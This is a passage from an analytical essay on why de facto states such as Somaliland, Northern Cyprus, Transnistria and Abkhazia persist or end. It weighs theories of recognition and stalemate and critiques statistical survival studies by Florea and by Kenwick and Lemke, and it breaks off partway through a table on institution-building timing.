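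Somaliland's political case rests on its record of peacemaking and elections. An opinion article on allAfrica describes how clan elders disarmed the militias and how a 1993 conference in the town of Borama, funded by local families and businesses with almost no foreign money, settled the form of government. The 2003 presidential election was decided by about 80 votes, and the loser accepted the result. Opposition candidates won the presidency in 2010 and 2024. Few of the region's recognised states can match that record, though Somaliland often holds its elections late. The article takes Somaliland's side throughout.

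For 34 years this record earned Somaliland visits, aid projects and representative offices, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did so on 26 December 2025. By then its location had become more valuable. It lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, where the Houthi movement had been attacking Israel and Red Sea shipping since late 2023. Somaliland's government had not recently improved. It had lost Las Anod in 2023, and in December 2025 its forces confronted protesters in Borama in a dispute over a cultural gathering, with reported civilian deaths. The timing fits Coggins's emphasis on security interests much better than the idea that recognition rewards good government.

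Somaliland's record at home may still have mattered in a weaker sense. Israel could open an embassy and plan joint projects only because Somaliland had a government that controlled its capital and port, and that government had kept the territory separate until an outside power needed it.

### The response to Israel's recognition

Somalia rejected the recognition at once, and its president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, accused Israel of wanting a naval base. Africanews' *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026) reports criticism from the Arab League, the African Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation as well. As of early November 2026, no other UN member had followed Israel.

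Somalia has worked to prevent wider recognition of Somaliland. In allAfrica's *Somalia Urges Arab States to Block Wider Recognition of Somaliland* (2026), its state minister for foreign affairs says that Mogadishu is watching for moves by other countries and has been in direct contact with the Trump administration. Parent states also back one another's territorial integrity, as Cyprus and Somalia have done. After the speaker of Somalia's parliament telephoned the leader of Northern Cyprus in August 2026, Somaliland promptly asked Cyprus and Greece to reconsider their position on its own claim to statehood, according to allAfrica. Somalia's foreign ministry replied that its policy on Cyprus had not changed.

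The African Union's opposition may matter most. *Power and Proximity*, a study of six secessionist movements, argues that none can achieve statehood without support from its region, because neighbours supply help, present the conflict to the rest of the world and shape the policy of the great powers. The cases above fit this claim fairly well. East African states sponsored the talks on Sudan, and Australia led the force that entered East Timor. The African Union has admitted Eritrea and South Sudan, whose parent states had agreed to their independence. Its fact-finding mission to Somaliland in 2005 reported that the case was historically unique and need not set a precedent, but the organisation did not act on this finding. According to Axadle's *African Union Commends Progress on Somalia's Elections*, its Peace and Security Council again declared its respect for Somalia's unity and territorial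 integrity on 25 November 2026, and rejected foreign interference without naming a country.

The United States has sent contradictory signals. In October 2026 President Trump described Somaliland as a different country from Somalia, and thousands of people rallied in Hargeisa to thank him and ask for formal recognition (allAfrica). The following month a US government report to Congress stated that Washington still recognises Somalia's sovereignty over the whole country, including Somaliland. According to Axadle's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia's Sovereignty, Including North Western State of Somalia*, the report also describes relations with Somaliland as constructive and seeks closer cooperation on security, infrastructure and trade. Huddleston tries to measure this kind of movement short of recognition.

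Somaliland's experience so far is evidence against the theory that good government earns recognition, but it does not distinguish between the other two theories. Somalia refuses consent, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council has recognised Somaliland, so both theories predict that it will remain outside the United Nations. American recognition without Somalia's consent would be a better test of the two.

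### What one recognition changes

Israel's recognition has given Somaliland ordinary diplomatic relations with one state. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar visited in January 2026, and Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June. In late October Israel's ambassador, Michael Lotem, became the first from any UN member to present his credentials in Hargeisa. Israel has trained 50 Somaliland water engineers and plans projects including a desalination plant at the port of Berbera, according to JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world's first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026). Somaliland's president, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, said in September that he hoped security cooperation would begin by the end of the year. He did not rule out an Israeli military presence, but later said there had been no talks about a base.

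An Israeli base could turn Israel into something like a patron, which Somaliland has never had, but it could also make the territory a target. Within days of Israel's recognition, the Houthi leader threatened to attack any Israeli presence there.

Recognition by one state leaves most of the differences between a de facto state and a recognised one in place. It provides none of the benefits that Fazal and Griffiths say new states have gained since 1945, among them UN membership, which gives some protection against conquest, and access to IMF loans and UN aid. The American report to Congress still lists Somaliland's contested status among the main obstacles to investment, banking and trade. Limited recognition has not guaranteed security either. Biafra was defeated although five states had recognised it, and Russia annexed Donetsk and Luhansk seven months after recognising them.

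Recognition by one small or middling power also does little to persuade others. Coggins's ratio of 28 applies to great powers, and Israel is not one. According to the Palestinian news agency Wattan, Somaliland's envoy to Israel, Mohamed Haji, expects American recognition to lead other states to follow, as he says it did for Kosovo. The comparison is reasonable, but Kosovo had more support from the start. Britain and France joined the United States in recognizing it within a day, and most of the European Union followed. Somaliland's neighbours are mostly hostile to its claim. China, which claims Taiwan and objects to Somaliland's ties with the government there, could veto Somaliland's admission to the United Nations. Even Kosovo still has no UN seat eighteen years after declaring independence.

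## Why some de facto states last for decades without a settlement

Northern Cyprus has had its own government since the mid-1970s, Transnistria since 1990 and Abkhazia since it won its war with Georgia in 1993. None of them has general recognition, and none has rejoined the state it broke away from. To maintain the stalemate, someone has to pay the soldiers, cover the budget deficit, guard the ceasefire line and turn down offers of a settlement. The territory is in danger when someone stops doing one of these things and nobody else takes over.

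### What keeps a stalemate going

A de facto state's most important support is usually a patron's threat to intervene, which makes war too risky for the parent state. Even when there is no patron, the parent state may decide that the territory is not worth the trouble of recovering. Cenuşa, in *The Forced Dissolution of Northern Karabakh*, gives three reasons why Moldova will not use force as Azerbaijan did. As a candidate for European Union membership, it has to settle its conflicts peacefully. Its constitution has made it neutral since 1994, and its governments neglected the army. The present government also regards force as taboo. Moldova is in no hurry to reach a settlement either, since Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 while still divided.

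Peacekeepers separate the two armies, which, Kolstø points out, favours the separatists. The parent state has lost territory and so has more reason to restart the war, so peacekeepers in effect serve as extra border guards for the separatists. Florea finds that separatists are more likely to provide public services where peacekeepers are present. This fits Kolstø's point, though governments may also prefer to send peacekeepers to places that are already calm. Peacekeepers offer little protection if the parent state is willing to advance past them, as Croatia did in 1995.

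Finally, the population helps sustain a de facto state. War often drives out the people who would have wanted to rejoin the parent state. Georgians made up 45% of Abkhazia's population in 1989 and the Abkhaz 18%, but most of the Georgians fled in 1993. The territory that is now Northern Cyprus had a Greek Cypriot majority before 1974. Children born since these wars have learned the separatists' version of them at school.

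### King's argument that the stalemate pays

In *The Benefits of Ethnic War*, the political scientist Charles King (2001) compared Nagorno-Karabakh, Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. He argued that the chaos of war creates networks of profit, which later become the institutions of a state. Fighting destroys customs control, so whoever commands a road can tax or smuggle the goods that travel along it. After the ceasefire, the commanders become ministers and business owners. Their income depends on staying outside the parent state's tax system while still selling into its market. Officials in the parent state take a share, which King calls the complicity of central governments. He also argued that status matters, asking why anyone who could be president of a country would want to be mayor of a small city.

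Private profit can block a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, the ceasefire gave the government 50 points and the separatists 35, while a settlement that both sides kept would give them 100 to divide. Suppose the leaders on each side also earn money from smuggling, which they would lose under a settlement or in a new war.

| Smuggling income of each side's leaders | Ceasefire is worth, to the government's leaders | Ceasefire is worth, to the separatist leaders | Left over for a deal to share |
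|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 | Nothing |

In the last row, the ceasefire is worth 105 points to the two groups of leaders, more than any settlement could offer them. They would refuse a deal even if they trusted each other completely, and taxpayers on both sides would bear the cost.

The same profits also discourage war. If war would lose the government 15 points, it attacks once its chance of winning passes 65%. If its leaders would also lose 10 points of smuggling income, they wait until the chance passes 75%. Prelz Oltramonti, in *The political economy of protracted conflicts*, found that the people who profited from the stalemate in Abkhazia and South Ossetia opposed a settlement, but most of them also opposed a return to large-scale violence.

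At the Ergneti market, on the edge of South Ossetia, Georgians and Ossetians traded goods that had come from Russia untaxed. A new Georgian government closed the market in 2004 to stop the smuggling, and fighting broke out that summer. Georgia also sent more police and troops to the area, so the closure was not the only cause.

King's argument is weaker where little trade crosses the ceasefire line. The line between Azerbaijan and Nagorno-Karabakh was mined and closed, yet the ceasefire lasted 26 years, apart from outbreaks of fighting. In Cyprus, ordinary people could hardly cross between the two sides until 2003. The argument also assumes that the people who profit from this trade stay in power. Georgia's leaders in 2004 had come to office by promising to end corruption, so they lost little by closing the market.

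### Kolstø's five factors

King thought that the post-Soviet de facto states had become surprisingly strong, with armies, schools and economies about as well developed as those of their parent states. Kolstø argued that most were weak states with criminalised economies, so good state-building could not explain their survival. He attributed it to five other factors.

| Factor | What it predicts | A case that does not fit |
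|---|---|---|
| A shared identity built through symbols, schools and war memory | The population will resist a return | Turkish Cypriots voted to reunite with the south in 2004 |
| A large army relative to the population | Heavily armed territories last longest | Transnistria outlasted Nagorno-Karabakh with a smaller army |
| A weak parent state | The risk rises as the parent recovers | Northern Cyprus survives next to a much richer parent |
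| A patron | The territory falls if the patron leaves | Somaliland has never had one |
| Half-hearted international involvement | Determined mediation will bring a settlement | The UN's most ambitious plan, for Cyprus, failed |

The exceptions show that no single factor is necessary, and Abkhazia shows that one can replace another. Russia was still blockading Abkhazia in the 1990s, but Georgia had just been through a civil war and was unlikely to succeed in a new attack, and about 1,500 Russian peacekeepers stood on the ceasefire line. When Georgia recovered after 2003, Abkhazia needed a real patron, and by then Russia was willing to be one.

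This flexibility also makes the list hard to test. Nearly every de facto state, including those that fell, has had several of the five factors. In 2019 Nagorno-Karabakh had a strong identity, a large army, a patron and ineffective mediators. Only the fifth factor, a weak parent state, was missing. Kolstø does not say how much each factor weighs, so the list is more useful for explaining survival in hindsight than for predicting it.

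In 2006 Kolstø judged a federal settlement with the parent state to be the most likely end for most de facto states, followed by reabsorption, independence and union with the patron. Nine of the entities in his survey still existed then. In the twenty years since, parent states have retaken two by force (Tamil Eelam and Nagorno-Karabakh), one has won wide recognition (Kosovo), and six continue much as before. None has joined a federation. Kolstø had warned that the separatists' leaders would not bring about a federal settlement themselves and that the push would have to come from outside, but outside pressure has rarely been strong enough.

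### Northern Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. The arrangement broke down in 1963, and UN peacekeepers arrived the next year. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president to unite the island with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later, and by mid-August they held more than a third of Cyprus. Roughly 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and more than 40,000 Turkish Cypriots moved north. The north declared independence in 1983, and only Turkey has recognised it.

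The best chance to end the division of Cyprus came in 2004. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed a federation of a Greek Cypriot and a Turkish Cypriot constituent state. The Turkish Cypriots would have given up some territory, and Turkey would have cut its garrison in stages from tens of thousands of soldiers to 650. The plan needed the approval of both communities, which voted separately on 24 April. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted for it, but about 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it.

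Kolstø explains the result by each side's incentives. Turkey wanted to join the European Union and pushed Northern Cyprus into a more conciliatory position. The Greek Cypriots were going to enter the EU a week later whatever they decided, so they had a veto and little reason to vote yes. In the bargaining example, this would be like adding points to what the government already gets from the ceasefire. Greek Cypriots also objected to the plan itself, which would have let Turkish soldiers stay for years and limited how many refugees could go home. Their president, Tassos Papadopoulos, urged them to reject it.

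The 2004 vote on reunifying Cyprus does not fit most explanations of why de facto states persist. If Kolstø's nation-building factor explained the outcome, most voters in the north would have rejected reunification, but most approved it. If King's argument held, the local elite would have blocked the plan, but the north's veteran leader, Rauf Denktaş, campaigned against it and lost. Turkey, the north's patron, had also agreed to it. Northern Cyprus still exists because voters in the Republic of Cyprus, the parent state, refused to take it back on the terms offered.

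Martinez (2021), in *As A Matter De Facto*, proposes a theory that fits the Turkish Cypriot vote. She argues that what a de facto state wants depends on its military, economic and administrative capacity relative to its parent's. A stronger one will seek independence, as Somaliland does. One of roughly equal strength will prefer the status quo, which is how she reads Taiwan. A weaker one will lean towards reunification. When Kolstø wrote, Greek Cypriots earned three to four times as much per head as Turkish Cypriots, who had much to gain from joining a richer state inside the EU.

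The theory explains later events less well. The north stayed poorer, but its voters changed their minds twice. Talks on a federation collapsed in 2017, and in 2020 voters narrowly elected Ersin Tatar, who wanted two separate states and had Turkey's open support. In October 2025 Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, defeated him with nearly 63% of the vote. Relative capacity changes too slowly to explain these reversals. Turkish policy, the failure of earlier talks and dissatisfaction with the government are more likely explanations.

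Erhürman met the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, in November 2025 and, with a UN envoy, in December. They agreed that the aim was a settlement based on political equality between the communities. Erhürman also wants a time limit for any new negotiations, and a guarantee that Turkish Cypriots will not return to their present isolation if the Greek Cypriots walk away. The second demand reflects the 2004 referendum, after which the Turkish Cypriots remained isolated despite voting yes. Full negotiations had not resumed by the end of 2025. Turkey, which would have to withdraw most of its troops under almost any settlement, still officially preferred two states.

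### Transnistria

Transnistria is a narrow strip of Moldova on the eastern side of the Dniester river. Its population is split about evenly among Moldovans, Russians and Ukrainians. The Russian-speaking managers who ran its factories broke away in 1990 because they feared Moldova would unite with Romania. A war in 1992 killed several hundred people on each side and ended when the Russian army units stationed there intervened. About 1,500 Russian soldiers remain, some of them as peacekeepers.

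Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, supported Transnistria for the next three decades by delivering gas that the local government did not pay for. Gazprom billed Moldova's gas company, which it partly owned. The Transnistrian government sold the gas cheaply to households and factories and kept the money. Gas also fuelled a Russian-owned power station that sold electricity to the rest of Moldova. Moldova got most of its power this way, at a price that successive governments found hard to refuse. Moldova was therefore financing the separatists and had reasons to continue, which is the kind of arrangement King described.

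Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it harder for Russia to support Transnistria. Ukraine closed its border with Transnistria in 2022, and Russia could no longer easily send troops or supplies. Moldova built up other sources of gas and electricity through Romania. Ukraine then let its transit contract with Gazprom expire, and Russian gas stopped reaching Transnistria on 1 January 2025. Gazprom could have sent some by a southern route through Turkey and the Balkans, but it refused, citing a debt that Moldova disputes. Homes in Transnistria lost heating and hot water in midwinter, most factories closed, and the government cut off electricity for hours each day.

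Transnistria survived the gas cutoff with help from others besides Russia, its patron. The EU paid for emergency gas from the start of February, and two weeks later a Hungarian company began supplying gas that Russia financed. Moldova could have blocked both deliveries but let them through. Tiraspol turned down a larger European aid package that came with conditions, including higher energy prices.

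Cenuşa had anticipated Moldova's reasoning more than a year earlier, warning that uncoordinated pressure could cause a social and economic collapse in Transnistria and send refugees into the rest of the country. Reunification would also be expensive, because Moldova would take on several hundred thousand people used to almost free gas, many of them pensioners. Many would also be likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. Transnistria survived the winter of 2025 partly because Moldova did not want it to collapse suddenly.

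Toal and O'Loughlin report in *Frozen Fragments, Simmering Spaces* that in December 2014 about 75% of each of Transnistria's three main ethnic groups wanted to join Russia in the long run. But by 2021 about two-thirds of Transnistria's exports went to Moldova and the EU. Martinez's theory would predict growing interest in reunification with Moldova now that the parent state is stronger, but it leaves out joining Russia, the patron, which most Transnistrians favored in 2014.

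Transnistria is also losing people. Kolosov calculates in *Internal and External Sovereignty of Post-Soviet Unrecognized States* that deaths there exceeded births by 31,800 between the censuses of 2004 and 2015. In Moldova, which has about six times the population, the figure was 29,700 over a similar period. About a quarter of Transnistria's workforce went abroad to work each year, mostly to Russia. Cheap housing and utilities drew some Moldovan pensioners to Transnistria, and in 2017–2019 slightly more people arrived than left. The gas supply that made those low prices possible stopped in 2025.

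### Abkhazia

Abkhazia has the liveliest politics of the three. Crowds have stormed government buildings and forced out three presidents: Alexander Ankvab in 2014 over passports for the remaining Georgians, Raul Khajimba in 2020 over a contested election, and Aslan Bzhania in 2024 over property rights for Russian investors. Abkhaz politicians compete fiercely over who should govern and how close to be to Russia, but they and the protest movements agree that the territory should stay separate from Georgia.

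The best evidence on whether ordinary people agree comes from surveys that Toal and O'Loughlin ran with Russian colleagues in March 2010 and December 2014. They interviewed 1,000 people in Abkhazia in 2010. The second survey used a new sample with a similar ethnic mix, so comparing the two shows how the views of groups changed, but not those of individuals. Nearly 10,000 people took part in all their surveys across the four post-Soviet de facto states.

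| Question | Abkhaz | Armenians | Russians | Georgians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia's final status | Strong majority for the current separate status | About half for the current status | Most prefer joining Russia | About half for the current status |
| Russian troops | Strong majority want their protection | Strong majority want their protection | Strong majority want their protection | Under a third want them to stay permanently |
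| End of the Soviet Union (2014) | Mostly "wrong step" | Mostly "wrong step" | Mostly "wrong step" | 58% "right step" |

The Abkhaz, who were less than a fifth of Abkhazia's population in 1989, have the most to lose from any change in its status. They control almost all of its politics. The president is always Abkhaz, and only about 15% of members of parliament came from other groups at the time of the surveys. Joining Russia or returning to Georgia would end that control.

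The Georgian answers are harder to interpret. Toal and O'Loughlin think that many Georgians chose the current status as the least bad option, since union with Russia would almost certainly rule out a later return to Georgia. Some may also have been unwilling to tell an interviewer that they wanted Georgian rule. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of loyalty to Abkhazia.

Nearly half the respondents across the four territories thought their republic was a card in international games, so people can value a patron's protection without trusting it to last. In autumn 2020, Kolosov's team held seven focus groups in Abkhazia and six in Transnistria, choosing participants by age, sex, ethnicity and place of residence. Participants valued independence highly, but some were disappointed that thirty years of it had brought neither prosperity nor normal relations with other countries. Focus groups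 cannot show how common a view is, but these suggest that the memory of war unites people less as time passes, which Kolosov expects of all such territories.

### How quiet decades end

Toal and O'Loughlin call these conflicts "simmering, not frozen", and the bargaining example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the government's chance of winning is 50% at the ceasefire and rises by half a point a year as its economy grows. Fighting would lose it the equivalent of 15 points, so it attacks once its chance passes 65%. The ceasefire holds for thirty years, and war breaks out in the thirty-first. An observer who judged the risk by the number of quiet years would have become more confident of peace each year while the danger was growing.

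Nagorno-Karabakh nearly fit this pattern. Eurozine's *Uncertain territory* listed it as one of four "enduring" de facto states of the former Soviet Union, with Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria. Before it fell, the warning signs were more visible in Azerbaijan's defence budget than on the ceasefire line.

Delay helps whichever side is gaining strength faster. That is often the parent state, because it usually has more people, can borrow abroad and can trade freely. A strong patron can cancel this advantage. Georgia has recovered since the 1990s, but it would still have to fight Russian troops to retake Abkhazia. China's army has grown far faster than Taiwan's, and Kolstø already thought in 2006 that China would overrun the island without US protection. Moldova is gaining strength peacefully. As it builds more power lines to Romania, it needs Transnistria less, while Transnistria becomes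 more dependent on it.

### Whether older de facto states are safer

King told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014 that the longer Ukraine failed to regain its separatist areas, the better their chance of splitting off indefinitely. Many people share the intuition that de facto states become more secure as they age, and the numbers seem to support it.

The 18 de facto states that still existed when Florea's data ended in 2011 were all more than ten years old. Over the next fourteen years, only one of them undisputedly ended, a rate of 0.4% a year over about 250 state-years, compared with 2.1% in his whole data set. The rate rises to 1.2% if the recognition of Palestine and the settlement in Mindanao also count. Three newer entities, Donetsk, Luhansk and the southern Yemeni council, all ended within nine years, a rate of 13% a year over about 23 state-years combined. These rates are uncertain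 because they rest on few endings, and Russia ended two of the three newer entities on the same day. The older group's true rate could be as high as 2.2%, about the same as in the whole data set.

Even if the difference is real, it may not mean that any de facto state becomes safer as it ages. Suppose 100 de facto states begin at once. Half are fragile, with a constant 10% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a constant 1% chance.

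| Age | Fragile ones left | Sturdy ones left | Average chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 17 | 45 | 3.5% |
| 20 years | 6 | 41 | 2.2% |
| 30 years | 2 | 37 | 1.5% |

In this example, the average risk falls by almost three-quarters with age because the fragile de facto states drop out, even though no individual state becomes safer.

If age protected de facto states, each one would become steadily more secure. Abkhazia's security did improve, but in a single year, 2008, when Russia recognised it and stationed troops there permanently. Transnistria was more vulnerable at 34, when its gas supply stopped, than it had been at 20. Nagorno-Karabakh was weaker at 31 than at any time since its ceasefire. In all three cases the changes came from decisions by patrons, neighbours and parent states.

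Age may still affect how a de facto state ends. Florea finds that separatists who have held territory for a long time are more likely to provide governance, and thirty years of separate schooling should make people less willing to rejoin the parent state. That could make a negotiated return less likely without making conquest harder. But the Turkish Cypriots voted for reunification thirty years after the island was divided, so even this effect is uncertain.

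King's own example did not turn out as he expected. Donetsk and Luhansk stayed out of Ukraine's control, but Russia, their patron, annexed them after eight years. For an entity that has already lasted thirty years, a forecaster should start from a lower annual chance of ending than Florea's average, perhaps around 1%. The forecaster should raise that estimate as soon as the patron withdraws soldiers or the parent state begins to rearm, even if the ceasefire line has been quiet.

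## What predicts survival: two statistical studies and their limits

The cases from Krajina to Nagorno-Karabakh suggest that a de facto state is in danger when its patron withdraws or its parent state rearms. Case histories make it hard to tell how much each factor matters, because several usually change at once. Two statistical studies have tried to separate their effects. Florea's 2017 article on the survival of de facto states covers his 34 cases, and Kenwick and Lemke's study covers their 145 territorial contenders. Both use a competing risks model, which estimates a separate hazard rate for each way of ending.

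### How a competing risks model works

The model can be written in one line:

hₖ(t) = h₀ₖ(t) × v × exp(β₁ₖx₁ + β₂ₖx₂ + …)

- k is the way of ending, such as force or agreement.
- t is the entity's age in years.
- hₖ(t) is the hazard, the chance that an entity still in existence at age t ends in way k within the next year.
- h₀ₖ(t) is the baseline hazard, which applies when every factor is zero. It can rise or fall with age in any pattern.
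- x₁, x₂ and so on are the factors, for example the number of rivals the parent state has that year.
- β₁ₖ, β₂ₖ and so on are the weights of the factors, estimated from the data. Each way of ending has its own set.
- exp turns the weighted sum into a multiplier. One more unit of x₁ multiplies the hazard by exp(β₁ₖ), which is called the hazard ratio.
- v is the "frailty", a multiplier shared by all the entities in one parent state. It stands for anything about that country the researchers did not measure. Kenwick and Lemke include it in their version of the model.

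Kenwick and Lemke estimate a coefficient of −0.477 for each rival of the parent state in their model of peaceful endings, which gives a hazard ratio of exp(−0.477), or 0.62. If a contender's chance of returning by agreement is 2% a year when its parent state has no rivals, it is about 1.2% with one rival and 0.8% with two.

The model estimates the weights by comparing each entity that ended with all the others that had reached the same age. Krajina fell in its fourth year, so the model compares it with every other de facto state in its fourth year. Years in which nothing ends therefore add very little information. A data set with 780 state-years and six reconquests provides only six comparisons for estimating the weights for reconquest.

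When the model estimates the hazard of reconquest, it treats entities that ended in other ways as censored. Eritrea, for instance, drops out in 1993, when it became a state. This is fine for describing the risk among entities that still exist. But it would be wrong to infer that Eritrea would otherwise have faced an average risk of reconquest, since its forces had just helped to defeat the Ethiopian army.

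### Florea's four predictors

Florea's article tests four explanations for how de facto states end. His later study of rebel governance describes how he measures the first three in the table. The measure for the fourth comes from Polity, a data set that rates the political systems of recognised states.

| Factor | Measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outside military support | One point each for weapons, foreign troops, foreign advisers, training abroad and safe havens | 0 to 5 |
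| Governance | One point for each of ten institutions | 0 to 10 |
| Fragmentation | Number of factions that make demands on the territory's behalf | 1 to 21 in the data |
| Veto players in the parent state | Polity's score for limits on the chief executive's power | 1 to 7 |

The ten institutions are an executive, a legislature, courts, a central bank, a foreign affairs office, media outlets, schools, a welfare system, police and a civilian tax system. Transnistria scored 7 in its first year and 10 every year from 1992 to 2011, while Gagauzia never scored more than 2. Tamil Eelam scored 4 for military support until 1988 and 1 after India withdrew its help. Palestine has the most factions, with 21.

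Florea found that de facto states with more military support were less likely to return to their parent states by agreement or to become recognised states. Those with more institutions were more likely to become recognised. Only recognition by other states had a significant link to forcible reintegration, and none of the four factors did.

The finding on agreements fits the bargaining example, in which separatists can keep what they have without signing anything if their patron would send troops. The finding on statehood is less obvious, but most long-term patrons, such as Russia, Turkey and Armenia, had too little influence over other governments to bring about general recognition, and some did not want it.

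Foreign support had no clear effect on reconquest, which is surprising because a patron's threat to intervene seems to be the main protection in many cases. The measure may explain this. It counts kinds of help, so a small training camp abroad scores as much as 40,000 troops on the ground, and it does not record whether the patron would fight. Krajina and Biafra both had foreign arms, but no foreign army came to their rescue.

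The link between recognition and reconquest is also hard to interpret. Of the six entities that parent states retook, Biafra was recognised by five states and the others by almost none, while dozens of states have recognised survivors such as Taiwan and Palestine. This suggests that recognition protects, but it may only show which entities had powerful backers. A simple count also gives every government equal weight, whereas *Does recognition matter?* remarks that recognition by Nauru or Venezuela counts for little. The paper cites a six-level scale by the political scientist Deon Geldenhuys, which runs from entities that most states consider entitled to recognition down to those that nobody recognises. *Perennially Perishable?*, a study of 26 de facto states between 2001 and 2018, scored their internal sovereignty on seven indicators and also reported that partial recognition had a significant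 influence.

### Rivals of the parent state

Kenwick and Lemke instead asked what prevents governments from conquering a contender or bargaining with it. They assumed that governments would rather conquer than bargain, because concessions encourage other contenders, and would rather bargain than tolerate the contender.

One explanation Kenwick and Lemke give is interference by the parent state's foreign rivals. They counted each parent state's rivals in each year, using a list of pairs of countries that see each other as threats. A rival can supply weapons, as Libya did for groups in northern Chad. It can also spoil negotiations by threatening to end its help if the separatists talk. Kenwick and Lemke argue that Abkhazia avoids serious talks with Georgia because Russia might withdraw its support in response. Georgia would then no longer need to negotiate and could attack.

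They added fifteen factors to their full models, including versions of Florea's four. The table converts their main results into hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, the data do not show whether the factor raises or lowers the hazard.

| Factor | Return by agreement | Return by force |
|---|---|---|
| One more rival of the parent state | 0.62 (0.40–0.97) | 0.69 (0.49–0.98) |
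| One more ally of the parent state | 0.52 (0.31–0.87) | 0.97 (0.71–1.34) |
| One more contender in the same country | 0.78 (0.65–0.93) | 0.88 (0.76–1.01) |
| Mountainous territory | 0.62 (0.28–1.34) | 0.47 (0.25–0.89) |
| Foreign military support | 0.96 (0.46–2.01) | 1.04 (0.53–2.05) |
| One more state recognises the contender | 0.95 (0.38–2.36) | 0.70 (0.27–1.80) |
| Contender split off from another, or lost a splinter group | 1.40 (0.58–3.39) | 0.63 (0.23–1.75) |
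| One more point of limits on the parent's executive | 1.26 at age ten, not significant | 0.86 (0.74–just under 1) |

Each additional rival lowers the yearly chance of a peaceful return by an estimated 37.9%, but the interval runs from 3% to 60%, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. In models with fewer controls, the effect appeared only once a contender had lasted about seven or fifteen years, depending on the model. Kenwick and Lemke advise caution about this pattern because it does not appear in the full model.

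The effect on forcible returns, a reduction of about 31%, is less certain. It was not significant in the simplest model and narrowly missed the usual threshold in the next. Kenwick and Lemke also compared each parent state with itself at different times, which controls for lasting features such as geography, and removed whatever was common to a given year. In that test, each rival cut the odds of a peaceful return by about 80%, but the effect on forcible returns was no longer significant. The evidence that rivals block agreements is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent reconquest.

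Mountains roughly halved the risk of forcible reintegration. Stronger domestic limits on the parent government's leaders also lowered it, by about 14% for each point on Polity's seven-point scale, though this result was barely statistically significant. More powerful parent states seemed more likely to reconquer, but that result was weaker still and disappeared in the test that compares each state with itself. A different measure of state capacity showed no effect either.

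None of Kenwick and Lemke's stand-ins for Florea's four factors had a significant effect on peaceful endings. Florea's findings might therefore not extend to a larger sample, but the test is weak. Kenwick and Lemke recorded foreign support only as present or absent, whereas Florea used six levels. They had no count of institutions, so they used the number of recognitions, which they considered conceptually similar. But the two can differ widely, as in Northern Cyprus, which has a full set of institutions and one recognition. Kenwick and Lemke's intervals are also wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the risk.

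If rivals keep contenders alive by arming them, contenders with foreign support should last longer, but in these data they do not. Governments often hide such help, so the records may be incomplete. Rivals may instead help contenders survive in another way, such as by tying down the parent state's army on a different border. Kenwick and Lemke examined all 77 rivalries in their data and found little sign that support for contenders had caused them.

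### Human rights treaties

Kenwick and Lemke's other main finding is that governments more deeply committed to human rights treaties are more likely to settle peacefully. They measured commitment with a score based on 23 major treaties. They argue that a contender can show outsiders evidence of abuses because it controls territory and can let investigators in, and that this evidence does more damage when the abuses also break a treaty. A government's treaty commitments may also make its promises to the separatists more believable, which would reduce the commitment problem.

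The size of this effect changes as the contender gets older, because the model includes an interaction with time. In the full model the weight for treaties is 1.324 − 0.483 × ln(t), where t is the contender's age and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how a typical difference in the treaty score (one standard deviation) multiplies the yearly chance of a peaceful return.

| Age of the contender | Multiplies the chance of a peaceful return by |
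|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 0.9 |

The effect is statistically significant only for about the first three and a half years. Even for a new contender, the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 1.06 to about 10. Because Florea counts only entities that have lasted at least 24 months, most de facto states are too old for the effect to matter.

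Treaties had no detectable effect on reconquest. Kenwick and Lemke illustrate this with the Naxalites, the Maoist rebels who held a large area of eastern and central India. After human rights groups sued, India's Supreme Court ordered the government in 2011 to disarm the tribal militias it was using against the rebels. The ruling made force harder to use, but the government kept using it, and in May 2025 Indian security forces killed the movement's leader.

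### Too few endings for so many factors

A rule of thumb in medical statistics is that a survival model needs about ten events for each factor it includes, though some statisticians accept five. Florea's data have six reconquests, six agreements and four cases of statehood, so even if only his four main factors are counted, there are one or two events of each type per factor. Kenwick and Lemke have 43 peaceful endings and 50 forcible ones for fifteen factors, or about three of each type per factor. Their results are more reliable than Florea's but still fall short of the standard.

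With so few events, a model can fit patterns that are only coincidences, a problem known as overfitting. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with statehood and half of all de facto states have it. There is a one in eight chance that the four that became states either all have it or all lack it. A researcher who checks ten such traits has a 74% chance of finding at least one that all four have or all four lack. For the six reconquests, the chance is still 27%.

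Even in larger samples, testing many factors can make some look significant by luck. If none of Kenwick and Lemke's fifteen factors affected reconquest, and each were tested independently, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one would look significant. Three did, and they are probably not all accidents, but the result for limits on the executive, which was barely significant, could well be one.

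Florea's 2020 study extended his list to 2016 and raised the number of cases from 34 to 40, but the number of endings remained sixteen, so the extra data have not yet helped much. The list also depends heavily on judgement. The new cases include the Islamic State and Azawad, although neither seems to meet Florea's own definition.

### Institutions built after the outcome was settled

South Sudan and East Timor became states with little administration of their own, which seems to contradict the finding that institutions help a de facto state win recognition. Part of the explanation is that the measure counts whether an institution exists, however badly it works. An executive scores a point if it is "at least minimally formalized".

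Timing is a more serious problem, because in all four cases an interim period came between the event that opened the way to independence and the year Florea counts as the end.

| De facto state | Event that opened the way | Year counted as the end | Who ran the territory in between |
|---|---|---|---|
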